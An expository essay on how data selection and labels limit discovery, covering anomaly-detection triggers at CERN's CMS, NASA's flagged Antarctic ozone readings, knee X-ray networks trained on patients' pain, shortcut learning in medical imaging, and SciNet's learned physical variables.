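GraphDOP could learn only from readings that somebody had kept. At the Large Hadron Collider, the ring at CERN where physicists collide protons, electronics take a few millionths of a second to delete almost everything the detectors pick up, because nobody could store it all. In the early 1980s, NASA's ozone software marked readings outside the expected range but kept them, and NASA's scientists went back to them. Many people have instead heard that NASA missed the ozone hole over Antarctica because the software set those readings aside.

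### How much the collider's detectors keep

Bunches of protons cross inside CMS, one of the LHC's two general-purpose detectors, about 40 million times a second. Physicists call the record of one crossing an event, and a system called the trigger selects which events to save. The first stage, Level 1, has a few microseconds to decide on each event, according to Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*. It passes on about 100,000 events a second. The fraction that survives is

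100,000 / 40,000,000 = 0.0025,

so Level 1 removes 99.75% of events. A second stage, the high-level trigger, examines the full detector readout of the survivors and stores some thousands a second, depending on running conditions. At 5,000 a second, for example, the experiment would keep one crossing in 8,000, or 0.0125%.

"An event rejected online can never be recovered," writes Vami. Most of the lost events are of familiar kinds, and CMS also keeps a small unselected sample, known as zero-bias data, by recording every crossing during short periods (Zipper 2024, conference talk).

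A random sample protects well against missing common processes but hardly helps with rare ones. Suppose an unknown process occurs once in a billion crossings, or about every 25 seconds. A sample of 100 million crossings covers the equivalent of 2.5 seconds, so it has about a one in ten chance of including even one example.

### Where the selection rules come from

Level 1 used 141 purpose-built algorithms in 2024 and accepted any event that satisfied at least one of them, according to the CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026). A typical algorithm adds up the momentum of the event's jets (sprays of particles) and accepts the event if the total exceeds a threshold. Zipper points out that physicists need to know what they are looking for to write such algorithms.

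In *Lessons from the Large Hadron Collider*, the philosopher Koray Karaca argues that data selection at ATLAS, the other general-purpose detector, is theory-laden because its criteria depend on the theories the experiment is supposed to test. In *A case study in experimental exploration*, Karaca (2017) maintains that the same procedure is exploratory despite the apparent circularity. On his account, an experiment is exploratory when its procedures widen the range of results it could produce. The theories influence the selection at ATLAS, but a broader strategy drives it. Karaca concludes that theory-ladenness is essential to this kind of exploration.

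The rule about jets fits his argument. Physicists expect heavy new particles to decay into energetic jets, which gives them a reason to set the threshold, but the rule accepts energetic jets from any source, so it could catch a particle that no theorist had predicted. But it would miss one that decayed into many low-energy particles, and no later analysis of the stored events could recover what was discarded. Even the searches that physicists call model independent involve theoretical assumptions, as *When theory-guidance walks hand-in-hand with experimental exploration* argues.

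### Triggers that score how unusual an event is

In 2024, CMS added two algorithms to Level 1 that don't look for any particular process. According to Quinnan (2024), AXOL1TL began taking data in May and CICADA followed in October. CMS trained both on zero-bias data, without labels or simulated new particles.

AXOL1TL works with particles and jets that the trigger has already reconstructed. *Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger* (2023) lists AXOL1TL's inputs as four electrons or photons, four muons, ten jets and the missing momentum, an imbalance that can mean something escaped undetected. Each has a momentum and two angles, for 57 numbers in all.

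The network is a variational autoencoder. One half, the encoder, compresses the inputs into a short list of means μⱼ and spreads σⱼ, and the other half tries to rebuild the inputs from them. Training reduces the rebuilding error together with a penalty,

½ Σ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²),

which is smallest when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1. The penalty pulls the means of common events towards zero, while events unlike the training data tend to land further out. The version that ran in 2024 used only the means for its anomaly score:

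score = Σ μⱼ².

An event with two means of 0.2 and −0.1 would score 0.05, while one with means of 2 and −1 would score 5. This calculation needs only the encoder, which is small enough to run on a programmable chip in less than a tenth of a microsecond.

CICADA starts from an earlier stage of the data, the energies that particles deposit in 4,032 sections of the calorimeters. A large autoencoder learns to reconstruct these energies and does so less accurately for unusual collisions. It is too big for the trigger, so a much smaller network learns to predict its reconstruction error.

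The two algorithms use little of the trigger's capacity. Vami reports that events that only they selected made up less than 1% of the Level 1 rate, or under about 1,000 a second. At ATLAS, a similar trigger called GELATO currently passes one event a second at Level 1 and one every ten seconds at the next stage. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) gives GELATO's targets for these stages as 500 and 10 events a second.

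### What the anomaly triggers have found

AXOL1TL and CICADA selected more than four billion events in 2024. More than four fifths of these had also passed an ordinary trigger, but almost 740 million would otherwise have been lost. When physicists looked at pairs of muons in the AXOL1TL events, two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, stood out, although the network had been given no description of either. AXOL1TL selected more strongly for the Z boson, the rarer and heavier of the two. The CMS Collaboration says this was not a search for new particles, and as of August 2026 it had not yet searched the new dataset for them.

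CMS has already used anomaly detection on stored events from 2016 to 2018. It looked for a heavy particle decaying into two lighter ones, each of which produces a jet with an unusual structure. None of the five methods found an excess that reached three standard deviations, and particle physicists usually require five standard deviations to claim a discovery. The search covered only pairs of jets with a high combined mass, where the ordinary triggers accept everything.

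One test did show that a learner can isolate a particle without labels. Suppose two samples of data contain different, unknown fractions of some signal, f₁ and f₂. Let L be the probability of an event's features if it is signal, divided by their probability if it is background. The event is then more likely in the first sample than in the second by a factor of

(f₁L + 1 − f₁) / (f₂L + 1 − f₂).

If f₁ is larger than f₂, this ratio rises with L. A network that learns to tell the samples apart as well as possible will therefore also rank events by how much they resemble the signal, even though nobody has labelled any event as signal or background.

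Vami describes how CMS tried this on jets, treating the top quark as the unknown. The network picked out a clear group of top quark jets. The physicists then scrambled its inputs one at a time to see which mattered, and compared the most anomalous jets with the rest. The anomalous jets had a mass of about 173 GeV, contained a bottom quark and had three prongs, which describes a top quark decay well. This would have been an impressive start on discovering the top quark if nobody had known about it. But the inputs already included the jet's mass, a score for bottom quarks and a measure of three-pronged structure, so physicists had supplied the terms for describing the anomaly.

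### Choices left in the inputs and thresholds

Similar decisions remain in the live triggers. AXOL1TL takes at most four muons from each event as input, so if an event contained twelve, the other eight would not directly affect its score. CICADA avoids that limit by using the energies before they are reconstructed as particles, but its inputs come only from the calorimeters.

The training data also define what counts as normal. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) reports that CMS used data from 2023, taken at a pile-up of 62, or about 62 proton collisions per crossing. The scores change if the pile-up or the detector's response changes, so CMS has to monitor and retrain the networks. A new process common enough to fill the training sample would also count as normal.

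People also decide what "unusual" means. In 2025 CMS replaced AXOL1TL's score with the squared reconstruction error, Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where xᵢ is an input and xᵢ′ is the network's reconstruction. The same event could rank highly under one definition and not under the other. Giacalone reports that the new version is more efficient than the old for most benchmark signals at the same total rate. These benchmarks simulate particles that theorists have already proposed. The network isn't trained on them, but they provide much of the evidence that one version is better than another.

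Finally, CMS sets five thresholds for each algorithm, from very loose to very tight, and the trigger's limited capacity determines how many events each can pass. The CMS Collaboration acknowledges that both algorithms favour events with many particles, high total jet momentum or a lot of missing momentum, which ordinary triggers typically catch anyway. The algorithms do recover some events below the ordinary thresholds, but events from a new process without these features could still fall below every threshold.

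### What NASA did with the low ozone readings

In October 1978, NASA launched the Nimbus 7 satellite, which carried the Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS). This instrument measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back from the atmosphere. Ozone absorbs some ultraviolet light, so scientists can use these readings to estimate the total ozone above the ground. They measure it in Dobson units (DU). At standard temperature and pressure, 100 DU would form a layer of pure ozone 1 mm thick.

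To calculate ozone from measured light, the software had to assume how ozone varies with height. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who worked on NASA's processing team, describe the method in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. The software used 21 standard profiles, based on earlier measurements, with totals between 200 and 650 DU. It could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. McPeters gave the lower cut-off as 180 DU in a letter that Pukelsheim (1990) printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. Nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983.

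The team was running about nine months behind, and when it processed the October 1983 data in June or July 1984, the number of flags over Antarctica jumped. The researchers first suspected the ageing instrument, then compared its results with the only ground readings they had, from the South Pole station. The station reported about 300 DU where TOMS measured less than 180. Its operators had used the wrong wavelengths, but nobody at NASA knew that. The team became confident only when the South Pole readings for October 1984 agreed with the satellite's, and in December 1984 it submitted a summary of the results to a conference in Prague.

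Meanwhile Jonathan Shanklin, of the British Antarctic Survey, was working through a backlog of paper ozone records from Halley Station. He had planned to reassure visitors at an open day that spray cans and Concorde were doing no harm. Instead he found that springtime ozone had been falling since the late 1970s, as UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* recounts. By 1984 it had fallen to about two thirds of its earlier level.

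*Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported the decline and suggested that chlorine was responsible. It came out in May, three months before Pawan Bhartia showed NASA's map in Prague. Its record went back to the 1950s, which the satellite's did not, but only the satellite could show that the loss covered the whole continent.

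The Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* gives the popular version, in which NASA had instructed its computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and found them only after the British paper appeared. McPeters blamed this story on a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview. The software did reject many low readings at first, but someone at NASA noticed them before 1985.

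Joseph Farman, the British paper's lead author, gave a more critical account in an oral history quoted in a reader's comment under Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017). He said that about 70% of the October data had flags and no one was looking, though he added that NASA had at least not deleted the readings. Bhartia and McPeters say the team found the problem within hours. They are defending their own work, but the conference submission of December 1984 supports them.

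### Recovering the readings

To process the low readings, NASA's team needed profiles for less than 200 DU. With no suitable balloon measurements to hand, it extended the existing profiles in a straight line. If P₂₀₀ and P₂₅₀ are the profiles for 200 and 250 DU, the profile for a total T is

P(T) = P₂₀₀ + ((T − 200) / 50) × (P₂₅₀ − P₂₀₀).

For 150 DU, this gives 2P₂₀₀ − P₂₅₀. A layer with 40 DU in the 250 DU profile and 30 DU in the 200 DU profile would therefore have 20 DU in the 150 DU profile. Later balloon flights showed that these profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, but the errors in total ozone were not large. The first maps already had the same basic pattern as modern ones.

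NASA later corrected errors unrelated to the flags. *Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer*, an archived NASA page, describes a reprocessing based on the instrument's entire 14.5-year record. It fixed a wavelength error of 0.2 nanometres that had shifted the ozone values by 3% relative to ground instruments. Such corrections would have been much harder if NASA had stored only the ozone totals. A *User's guide for the Solar Backscattered Ultraviolet (SBUV)* and TOMS tapes from 1978 to 1980 shows that NASA also kept uncalibrated light measurements and the calibration data needed to interpret them.

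### When a filter can be undone

Discarding some data doesn't always create an information limit on what we want to know. Suppose N events of one type occur and a filter keeps each with probability p. The expected number in storage is

n = pN,

so anyone who knows p can estimate N as n/p. If a trigger keeps one event in 500 at random and 12 are in storage, about 6,000 probably occurred. The other events are gone, and an estimate from only 12 is rough, but researchers can still study the type. If p is zero, n is zero however large N is, and the data-processing inequality rules out recovering anything about N from those stored events alone. Anomaly triggers are valuable mainly because they raise p above zero for some events that every ordinary rule rejects.

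A new particle would keep appearing as long as the collider ran, so CMS could change its trigger and catch the next one, whereas no satellite can go back and measure the Antarctic atmosphere of October 1983. But physicists need a reason to change the trigger, and the evidence for changing it may be in the events they deleted.

A concept limit is more likely with flagged data. Nimbus 4, an earlier satellite, had occasionally measured very low ozone over Antarctica after 1970, and scientists could not tell whether the values were errors. Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 about ozone readings near 200 DU at Halley. His letter reached an office that did not run the satellite instruments, and the team that did had not yet processed that season's data.

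If developers drop every flagged reading before training an AI system, they have in effect deleted those readings for the system, even though NASA still has them. A model trained only on the approved TOMS readings for October 1983 would have had a gap in its data where the ozone hole was. If it had also been given the flags, it might at least have learned that the gap was unusual, which is how NASA's own team first noticed the problem.

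## Medical images trained on experts' labels and on patients' outcomes

The flags on NASA's ozone readings could determine which data a model is trained on, while labels determine what it is trained to predict from them. Knee X-rays are useful for studying the effect of labels because researchers can pair the same image with either a radiologist's opinion of the joint or the patient's own report of how much it hurts.

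The radiologist's opinion is usually a Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a score from 0 to 4 for the severity of osteoarthritis. It reflects features such as bony growths around the joint (osteophytes) and a narrowed gap between the bones. Radiologists often disagree about the grade. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* (2026) cites reliability values between readers of 0.56 to 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A network trained to reproduce the grade can become very consistent, but its training doesn't reward finding anything else in the image. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* (2024) argues that such labels limit models to clinicians' current performance.

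### Two labels for the same knees

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays get the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade may miss damage inside it. The second explanation is plausible because doctors developed the grading system decades ago in white British populations.

In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues tested the two explanations with data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The data included 36,369 observations, one for each knee at each visit, from 4,172 people. They trained a network on 2,877 of these people to predict reported pain from the X-ray, and tested it on the other 1,295. The pain score ran from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning worse pain.

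To compare the network's prediction with the radiologists' grade, they fitted

pain = a + b·g + c·s,

where g is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, and s is a measure of how bad the knee looks. The size of b is then the gap in pain between the two groups among knees that look equally bad. With s left out, the gap was 10.6 points. It fell to 9.7 when s was the grade and to 6.1 when s was the network's prediction. The grade therefore accounted for (10.6 − 9.7)/10.6, or about 9% of the gap. The network accounted for 43%, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 56%. The same comparison for income and education gave smaller differences in the same direction.

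| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Share the grade accounts for | Share the network accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The network left more than half of the racial gap in pain unexplained, so *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* overstates the result when it says the network eliminated racial disparities in the assessment of X-rays. The network also predicted individual pain poorly, explaining 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

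When Pierson and colleagues sorted the network's predictions into five bins the same size as the five grades, the binned predictions still explained 15% of the variation, so the network's advantage did not come from a finer scale. The binned predictions matched the radiologists' grades on only 49% of knees, so the network was ranking different knees as bad. The choice of training patients also mattered. After training on data with no Black patients, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times after training on sets of the same size that included Black patients.

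### What the network may have found

The network may have found some kind of damage that radiologists have no name for. To check, Pierson and colleagues compared its predictions with 19 features that radiologists had scored on the same X-rays, including the grade. Together these features accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. Controlling for them barely changed how strongly the predictions were related to pain, which suggests that the remaining 27% contained information about pain.

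The Osteoarthritis Initiative had radiologists score most of those features only in people who developed visible osteoarthritis at some visit. The researchers entered zero for everyone else. Some of what looks new could therefore be small, familiar changes that nobody recorded because the knee looked healthy.

The network also had more help from radiologists than a summary of the study would suggest. Training reduced the total

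(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²,

where Y is the reported pain, each Cⱼ is one of the 19 radiologists' scores, the hats mark the network's predictions, and λ sets how much the scores count. Pierson and colleagues added the second term to steer the network towards medically meaningful features. The study is good evidence that a pain label gets more out of an X-ray than the grade does. It doesn't tell us how a network would do without any expert labels.

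Training on the pain label loosened the concept limit that relying on the grade had imposed. But the network outputs only one number for each knee, and Pierson and colleagues could not determine which features of the knee produced it. Until someone identifies those features, the better score won't give doctors a new idea about what makes knees hurt.

### Outcomes are also labels that people define

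Reported pain also depends on human judgment. The score comes from a questionnaire whose designers chose which activities to ask about, such as fully straightening the knee, and how to combine the answers. Researchers then chose 86.1 as the threshold for severe pain. *Machine Learning and ECG‐Derived Biomarkers for Objective Pain Assessment* (2026) adds that such ratings depend on how well a patient can communicate, and that the people providing care can bias them. But the pain label doesn't depend on what radiologists believe about knees, so researchers can use it to find where those beliefs are wrong or incomplete.

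Other outcomes have worse problems. Ziad Obermeyer, one of Pierson's co-authors, had earlier worked on a study of an algorithm that picked out high-risk patients for extra care. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) recounts that the algorithm used the cost of a patient's care to stand for how much care the patient needed. This label involved no expert's opinion, but it was a bad measure of need because less was spent on Black patients, who had less access to care. As a result, the algorithm underestimated their needs.

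A more recent study uses surgery as the label. In *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs*, Salman, Phadke and colleagues (2026) looked at patients who were about to have one knee replaced and used X-rays of the other knee to predict whether it too would be replaced within five years. A model using a single frontal X-ray had an AUC of 0.837. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the second replacement in that time gets a higher score than one who didn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The X-ray model's AUC was 0.114 higher than that of a model using eleven facts from the medical record and a severity grade, although software, not a radiologist, had assigned the grade.

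Operations are easy to count, but they depend on surgeons' decisions, which are informed by X-rays. Pierson and colleagues note that patients with higher grades are more likely to get surgery. In their data, the odds of having surgery were also about a fifth lower for Black patients than for others. A network trained to predict surgery will learn about both knees and who gets operated on, and the AUC doesn't show how much each contributes to its performance.

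### Sex in the retina and race in the chest X-ray

Other networks have detected things in medical images that specialists did not know how to detect. In the best known example, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017, final version 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97, both for volunteers in a British study and for patients at American clinics that screen for diabetic eye disease. The American clinics used several makes of camera, so a quirk of one camera is unlikely to explain the result.

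Later work supports the finding. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) also predicted sex from retinal photographs of people with diabetic eye disease, and cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance. *Investigating the capability of deep learning models to predict age* (2025) had some success with images of the front of the eye (AUCs between 0.73 and 0.88, depending on the type of image).

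Nobody has worked out which features the networks use. Poplin and colleagues mapped the regions that mattered, and their maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But they made the maps with smaller networks, not the ones that achieved the 0.97. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still calls the features behind the prediction elusive. People already had the category and supplied it to the networks, and the new finding was that a photograph of the retina contains information about it.

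In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on datasets not used in training. They define race as a social, political and legal category, so it is not obvious why X-rays would reveal it. They tested many possible explanations. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and models that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached at most 0.65. Networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital could still predict race, and networks given images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels could do so to a small extent.

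Gichoya and colleagues concluded that the networks were not relying on local differences in how hospitals take images. Several other papers contradict this conclusion. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that race can be predicted from a histogram, which counts the pixels at each brightness and ignores where they are. It also cites the patient's position during the X-ray as a major contributor. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes the ability to predict race largely to non-biological factors, though its own experiment covers one network trained on 15,000 images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that predictions of age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart held up at another institution, while predictions of race did not.

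These results can be reconciled. Success on other hospitals' images rules out that a network relies on a quirk of one clinic, but not that it relies on a practice many hospitals share. For instance, if hospitals across a country X-ray one group of patients lying down more often than another, a network could use a patient's position as a cue at any of them.

### Beans and beer

Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and others at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, had also tried to predict pain from knee X-rays. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) reported an AUC of 0.78 for extreme pain. A year later Hill, Schilling and Frances Koback published a study that gives reason for caution about such results. They trained networks on over 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the same source Pierson used, to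 predict whether people avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

The researchers call the result shortcut learning, in which a network predicts a label from something that happens to correlate with it in the data. They say the result was not mere chance, but they also write that the models are "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer", in a passage quoted in Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

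An invented example shows how little it takes. Suppose 100 people are X-rayed at each of two clinics, and 50 of them avoid beans at the first clinic but only 25 at the second. The clinics use different machines. A network learns to recognise the machine and nothing else, and gives everyone from the first clinic the same higher score. Two thirds of the people who avoid beans come from the first clinic (50 of 75), and so do two fifths of the others (50 of 125). If we count ties as half, then

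AUC = ½ + ½ (2/3 − 2/5) ≈ 0.63.

This happens to equal the study's figure for beans. Testing the network on a randomly held-out group of people would not expose the problem, because they would come from the same two clinics.

Differences between groups of people can have the same effect, even when the equipment plays no part. Men tend to drink more beer than women and to have larger knees, so a network could predict beer drinking from the size of the bones. It would then be using real anatomy without detecting any effect of beer. Some of the 0.73 may have come from patterns like this, so the study doesn't show that everything the networks used was an artefact of the equipment.

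Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* lists X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site among the patterns the networks used. Removing these patterns helped only slightly, because the networks found others. The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Hill concludes that "the burden of proof just goes way up" when researchers use these models to discover new patterns in medicine.

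The same problem occurs with serious medical questions. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023) describes networks that seemed to detect pneumonia or COVID-19 but had learned to recognize which hospital the image came from. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists networks that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so such a network works best on patients who have already been diagnosed.

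This is a serious objection to the hope that AI will find what people have missed. Radiologists don't know how to tell from an image of a healthy-looking knee whether the patient is in pain or whether the patient drinks beer, so a pattern's being unfamiliar to them is no evidence that it reflects something in the body.

### Tests that separate anatomy from artefacts

Hill and his colleagues qualify their own result by noting that a network able to learn a shortcut for one task doesn't necessarily use it for another. So each finding has to be tested separately, and Pierson's can be tested in several ways.

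Testing the network at a new site is one of the most useful checks, because a network that has learned to recognise certain clinics can't use that ability at a clinic it has never seen. Pierson and colleagues trained their network on four of the Osteoarthritis Initiative's five sites, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each site. On average it accounted for 31% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7% for the grade. That is less than the original 43%, so familiarity with the sites may have helped a little, but most of the effect remained. The test is limited because all five sites belonged to one study.

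Performance can fall more when a network is tested on images from a different hospital. *Simplifying Knee OA Prognosis* (2025) describes a network trained on Osteoarthritis Initiative X-rays to predict whether a knee would get worse. Its AUC was 0.808 on images from the Initiative and 0.709 on 274 cases from Far Eastern Memorial Hospital in Taiwan. This drop doesn't prove that the network used a shortcut, because the patients may also have differed.

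Researchers can also control for how the images were made. Pierson and colleagues controlled for the site, the visit, and the patient's age, sex, weight and drinking habits, among other things. Each extra point of predicted pain went with 0.94 points of reported pain before they added these controls and 0.77 points afterwards. Researchers can only control for things that someone has thought of and recorded, and this analysis did not control for the make of the X-ray machine.

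Researchers can also cover parts of the image. Salman and colleagues blanked out the borders of their X-rays, where technicians' markings tend to be, and erasing the leftover marks changed the AUC by less than 0.001. When they covered the joint itself, the model still predicted surgery nearly as well, with the AUC falling from 0.837 to 0.800. It may have used the bones and soft tissue around the knee, or signs of how the hospital takes its X-rays. All the images came from one institution, and the researchers say the result still needs testing elsewhere.

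Heatmaps are weaker evidence than they appear. Pierson's example shows the network responding to the joint, but the bean network also came with heatmaps, and according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) they were spurious. *Mask of Truth* (2025) makes the related point that a network analyzing photographs of the retina can focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature in it.

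The most convincing tests are interventions. *RoentMod* (2026) presents a system that alters chest X-rays, so researchers can change one thing in an image and see whether a network's diagnosis changes when it shouldn't. This tests what the network responds to, but establishing that a pattern in the image causes pain requires treating patients. If Pierson's network detects damage that the grade misses, replacing knees that have a low grade but a bad network score should relieve pain. Under a simulated rule that used the network's score in place of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. Pierson and colleagues call this analysis speculative, and they could not observe whether those patients would benefit.

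A test of the pain result at an outside hospital would be much easier to arrange, because the archive Salman and colleagues used from Emory University in Atlanta already links knee X-rays to records of patients' pain.

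## Neural networks that choose their own physical variables

Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a network on knee pain that gave one number per knee, and the researchers could not tell what that number stood for. Some physicists and computer scientists have built networks that must summarize their observations in a few internal numbers, which people can then compare with known quantities. If the numbers match quantities in physics textbooks, human variables may be a natural way to describe the world, but if they don't, the network may have found another way.

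Researchers call these internal numbers latent variables and usually obtain them with an encoder and a decoder, like those in the collider's AXOL1TL trigger. The encoder passes only a few numbers to the decoder, so this point in the network is called a bottleneck. Suppose the encoder receives 50 positions of a swinging pendulum but can pass on only two numbers, and the decoder must predict where the pendulum will be later. Training then tends to produce two numbers from which the decoder can calculate the whole motion.

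The size of the bottleneck means little unless the decoder is smooth, meaning that a small change in a latent variable makes only a small change in the prediction. Without a smooth decoder, a network could store two numbers in one latent variable, for example by alternating the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 to get 0.1324. With one, the network needs at least as many latent variables as there are independent ways for the system to vary that affect the answers.

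### SciNet and the angles of Mars

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, suggest that today's physical theories may be those that followed most naturally from earlier theories, rather than the simplest that fit the data. Their network, SciNet, receives an observation and a question about it. They tested it on four problems, all with simulated data.

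In one test, SciNet received 50 positions of a damped pendulum over five seconds and had to predict its position at another time. Its error was below 2% of the size of the swing. Of its three latent variables, one came to track the damping, another tracked the strength of the restoring force, and the third stayed almost constant. But the simulation varied only those two quantities, and varied them independently. SciNet's training also rewarded latent variables that were independent of each other. If the heavily damped pendulums had always had a stronger restoring force too, training would not have rewarded the network for separating the two.

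A test on qubits, the simplest quantum systems, relied less on this kind of help. SciNet received the probabilities of various measurement results and had to predict the probabilities for a new measurement. Its error dropped as the researchers added latent variables, until it had two for one qubit or six for a pair, the numbers that quantum theory gives. When they restricted the measurements to a set that could not determine the state, the error stayed high however many variables they added. The researchers could therefore tell from the errors, without using quantum theory, that the measurements provided too little information.

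The best-known test concerns the solar system. SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict both for the next 20 weeks, and later in training for 50. The data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations from Copernicus's lifetime. SciNet had two latent variables, and the researchers allowed each to change only by a constant amount every week:

r(next week) = r(this week) + b.

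The network learned the value of b. Its error was below 0.4% of a full circle, or about 1.4 degrees. Its two variables were mixtures of φ_E and φ_M, the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

The rule about constant steps explains much of this result. From Earth, Mars appears to go backwards for a while whenever Earth overtakes it, so its direction cannot change by a constant amount from one week to the next. Seen from the Sun, the simulated Earth advances about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars about 3.7. A mixture such as φ_E + 2φ_M also advances steadily, by about 14.2 degrees a week, so the two angles are not the only variables that satisfy the rule.

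Iten and colleagues also assumed circular orbits. The Sun's direction from Earth is then always φ_E plus half a turn, so one of the two inputs was already equivalent to a Sun-centred angle. Mars's real orbit is an ellipse, and its angle around the Sun gets up to about 11 degrees ahead of or behind steady motion. With real orbits, the same rule would instead favour the mean anomaly, an imaginary angle that astronomers use because it grows steadily.

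Nor do the variables tell us what is at the centre. If u(φ) is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction φ, and R_M and R_E are the sizes of the two orbits, then Mars appears from Earth in the direction of

R_M u(φ_M) − R_E u(φ_E).

Copernicus would read this as the position of Mars minus the position of Earth. In an Earth-centred scheme like Ptolemy's, the first arrow carries the centre of a small circle around the Earth, and the second carries Mars around the small circle. Both schemes use the same two angles. Iten and colleagues are right that SciNet learned to store its data in a Sun-centred way, but SciNet did not reach Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves.

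A later paper, *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), repeated the test with a network that learned how its variables change. Using two variables worked much better than using one, but adding a third or fourth lowered the error only slightly. The two variables changed at constant speeds, as expected for circular orbits.

Iten and colleagues argue that simulated data are acceptable because the theories behind them are well tested, and they hope to find new formulations that make the same predictions. This is reasonable, but simulated data cannot show that the theory behind them is wrong. Kepler gave up circular orbits because his best circular model missed Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars by 8 arcminutes. No search of SciNet's data could have found such a discrepancy, because the simulated Mars moved in a circle.

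### Counting the variables in a video

SciNet's inputs were angles, positions and probabilities, which someone had already picked out as worth recording. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, started from video instead. Their network received two consecutive frames, because a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving, and predicted the next two. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers (128 × 128 pixels in three colours), although just two numbers, its angle and angular velocity, describe the state of a simple pendulum.

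They trained a network with a much wider bottleneck and estimated how many dimensions its latent values filled, because predictions broke down well before the bottleneck could be narrowed to the right size. If the values fill d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r of any point grows in proportion to rᵈ. For example, if there are 10 neighbours within a distance of 1 and 160 within a distance of 2, then 2ᵈ = 16 and d is 4. A second network then compressed the latent values into that many variables.

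Chen, Huang and colleagues give the results in their *Appendix* for six systems whose true number of variables they knew. The last two columns below show the result of rounding each estimate in two ways.

| System | Data | True number | Estimate | Nearest whole number | Nearest even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | Simulated | 2 | 2.19 | 2 | 2 |
| Reaction and diffusion of chemicals | Simulated | 2 | 2.16 | 2 | 2 |
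| Single pendulum | Simulated | 2 | 2.05 | 2 | 2 |
| Rigid double pendulum | Filmed | 4 | 4.71 | 5 | 4 |
| Swing stick (a desk ornament) | Filmed | 4 | 4.89 | 5 | 4 |
| Elastic double pendulum | Simulated | 6 | 5.34 | 5 | 6 |

The researchers rounded to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. Without this knowledge of mechanics, half of the answers would be wrong. Even so, reducing tens of thousands of pixel values to between four and five dimensions is impressive. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes a related method that rounds to the nearest whole number and is designed to find variables that change smoothly over time.

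Chen and colleagues also applied their method to videos of three systems for which the correct number of variables is unknown. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), it found 8 variables for an air dancer (a fabric figure that a fan keeps waving), 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire. The lava lamp and fire videos came from YouTube, and a video shows the heat that drives a lava lamp only through the shapes and movements it causes. The air dancer was a 41-centimetre-high toy. It often stood upright when powered by its 9-volt battery, so the researchers used a 6.7-volt supply to get chaotic motion.

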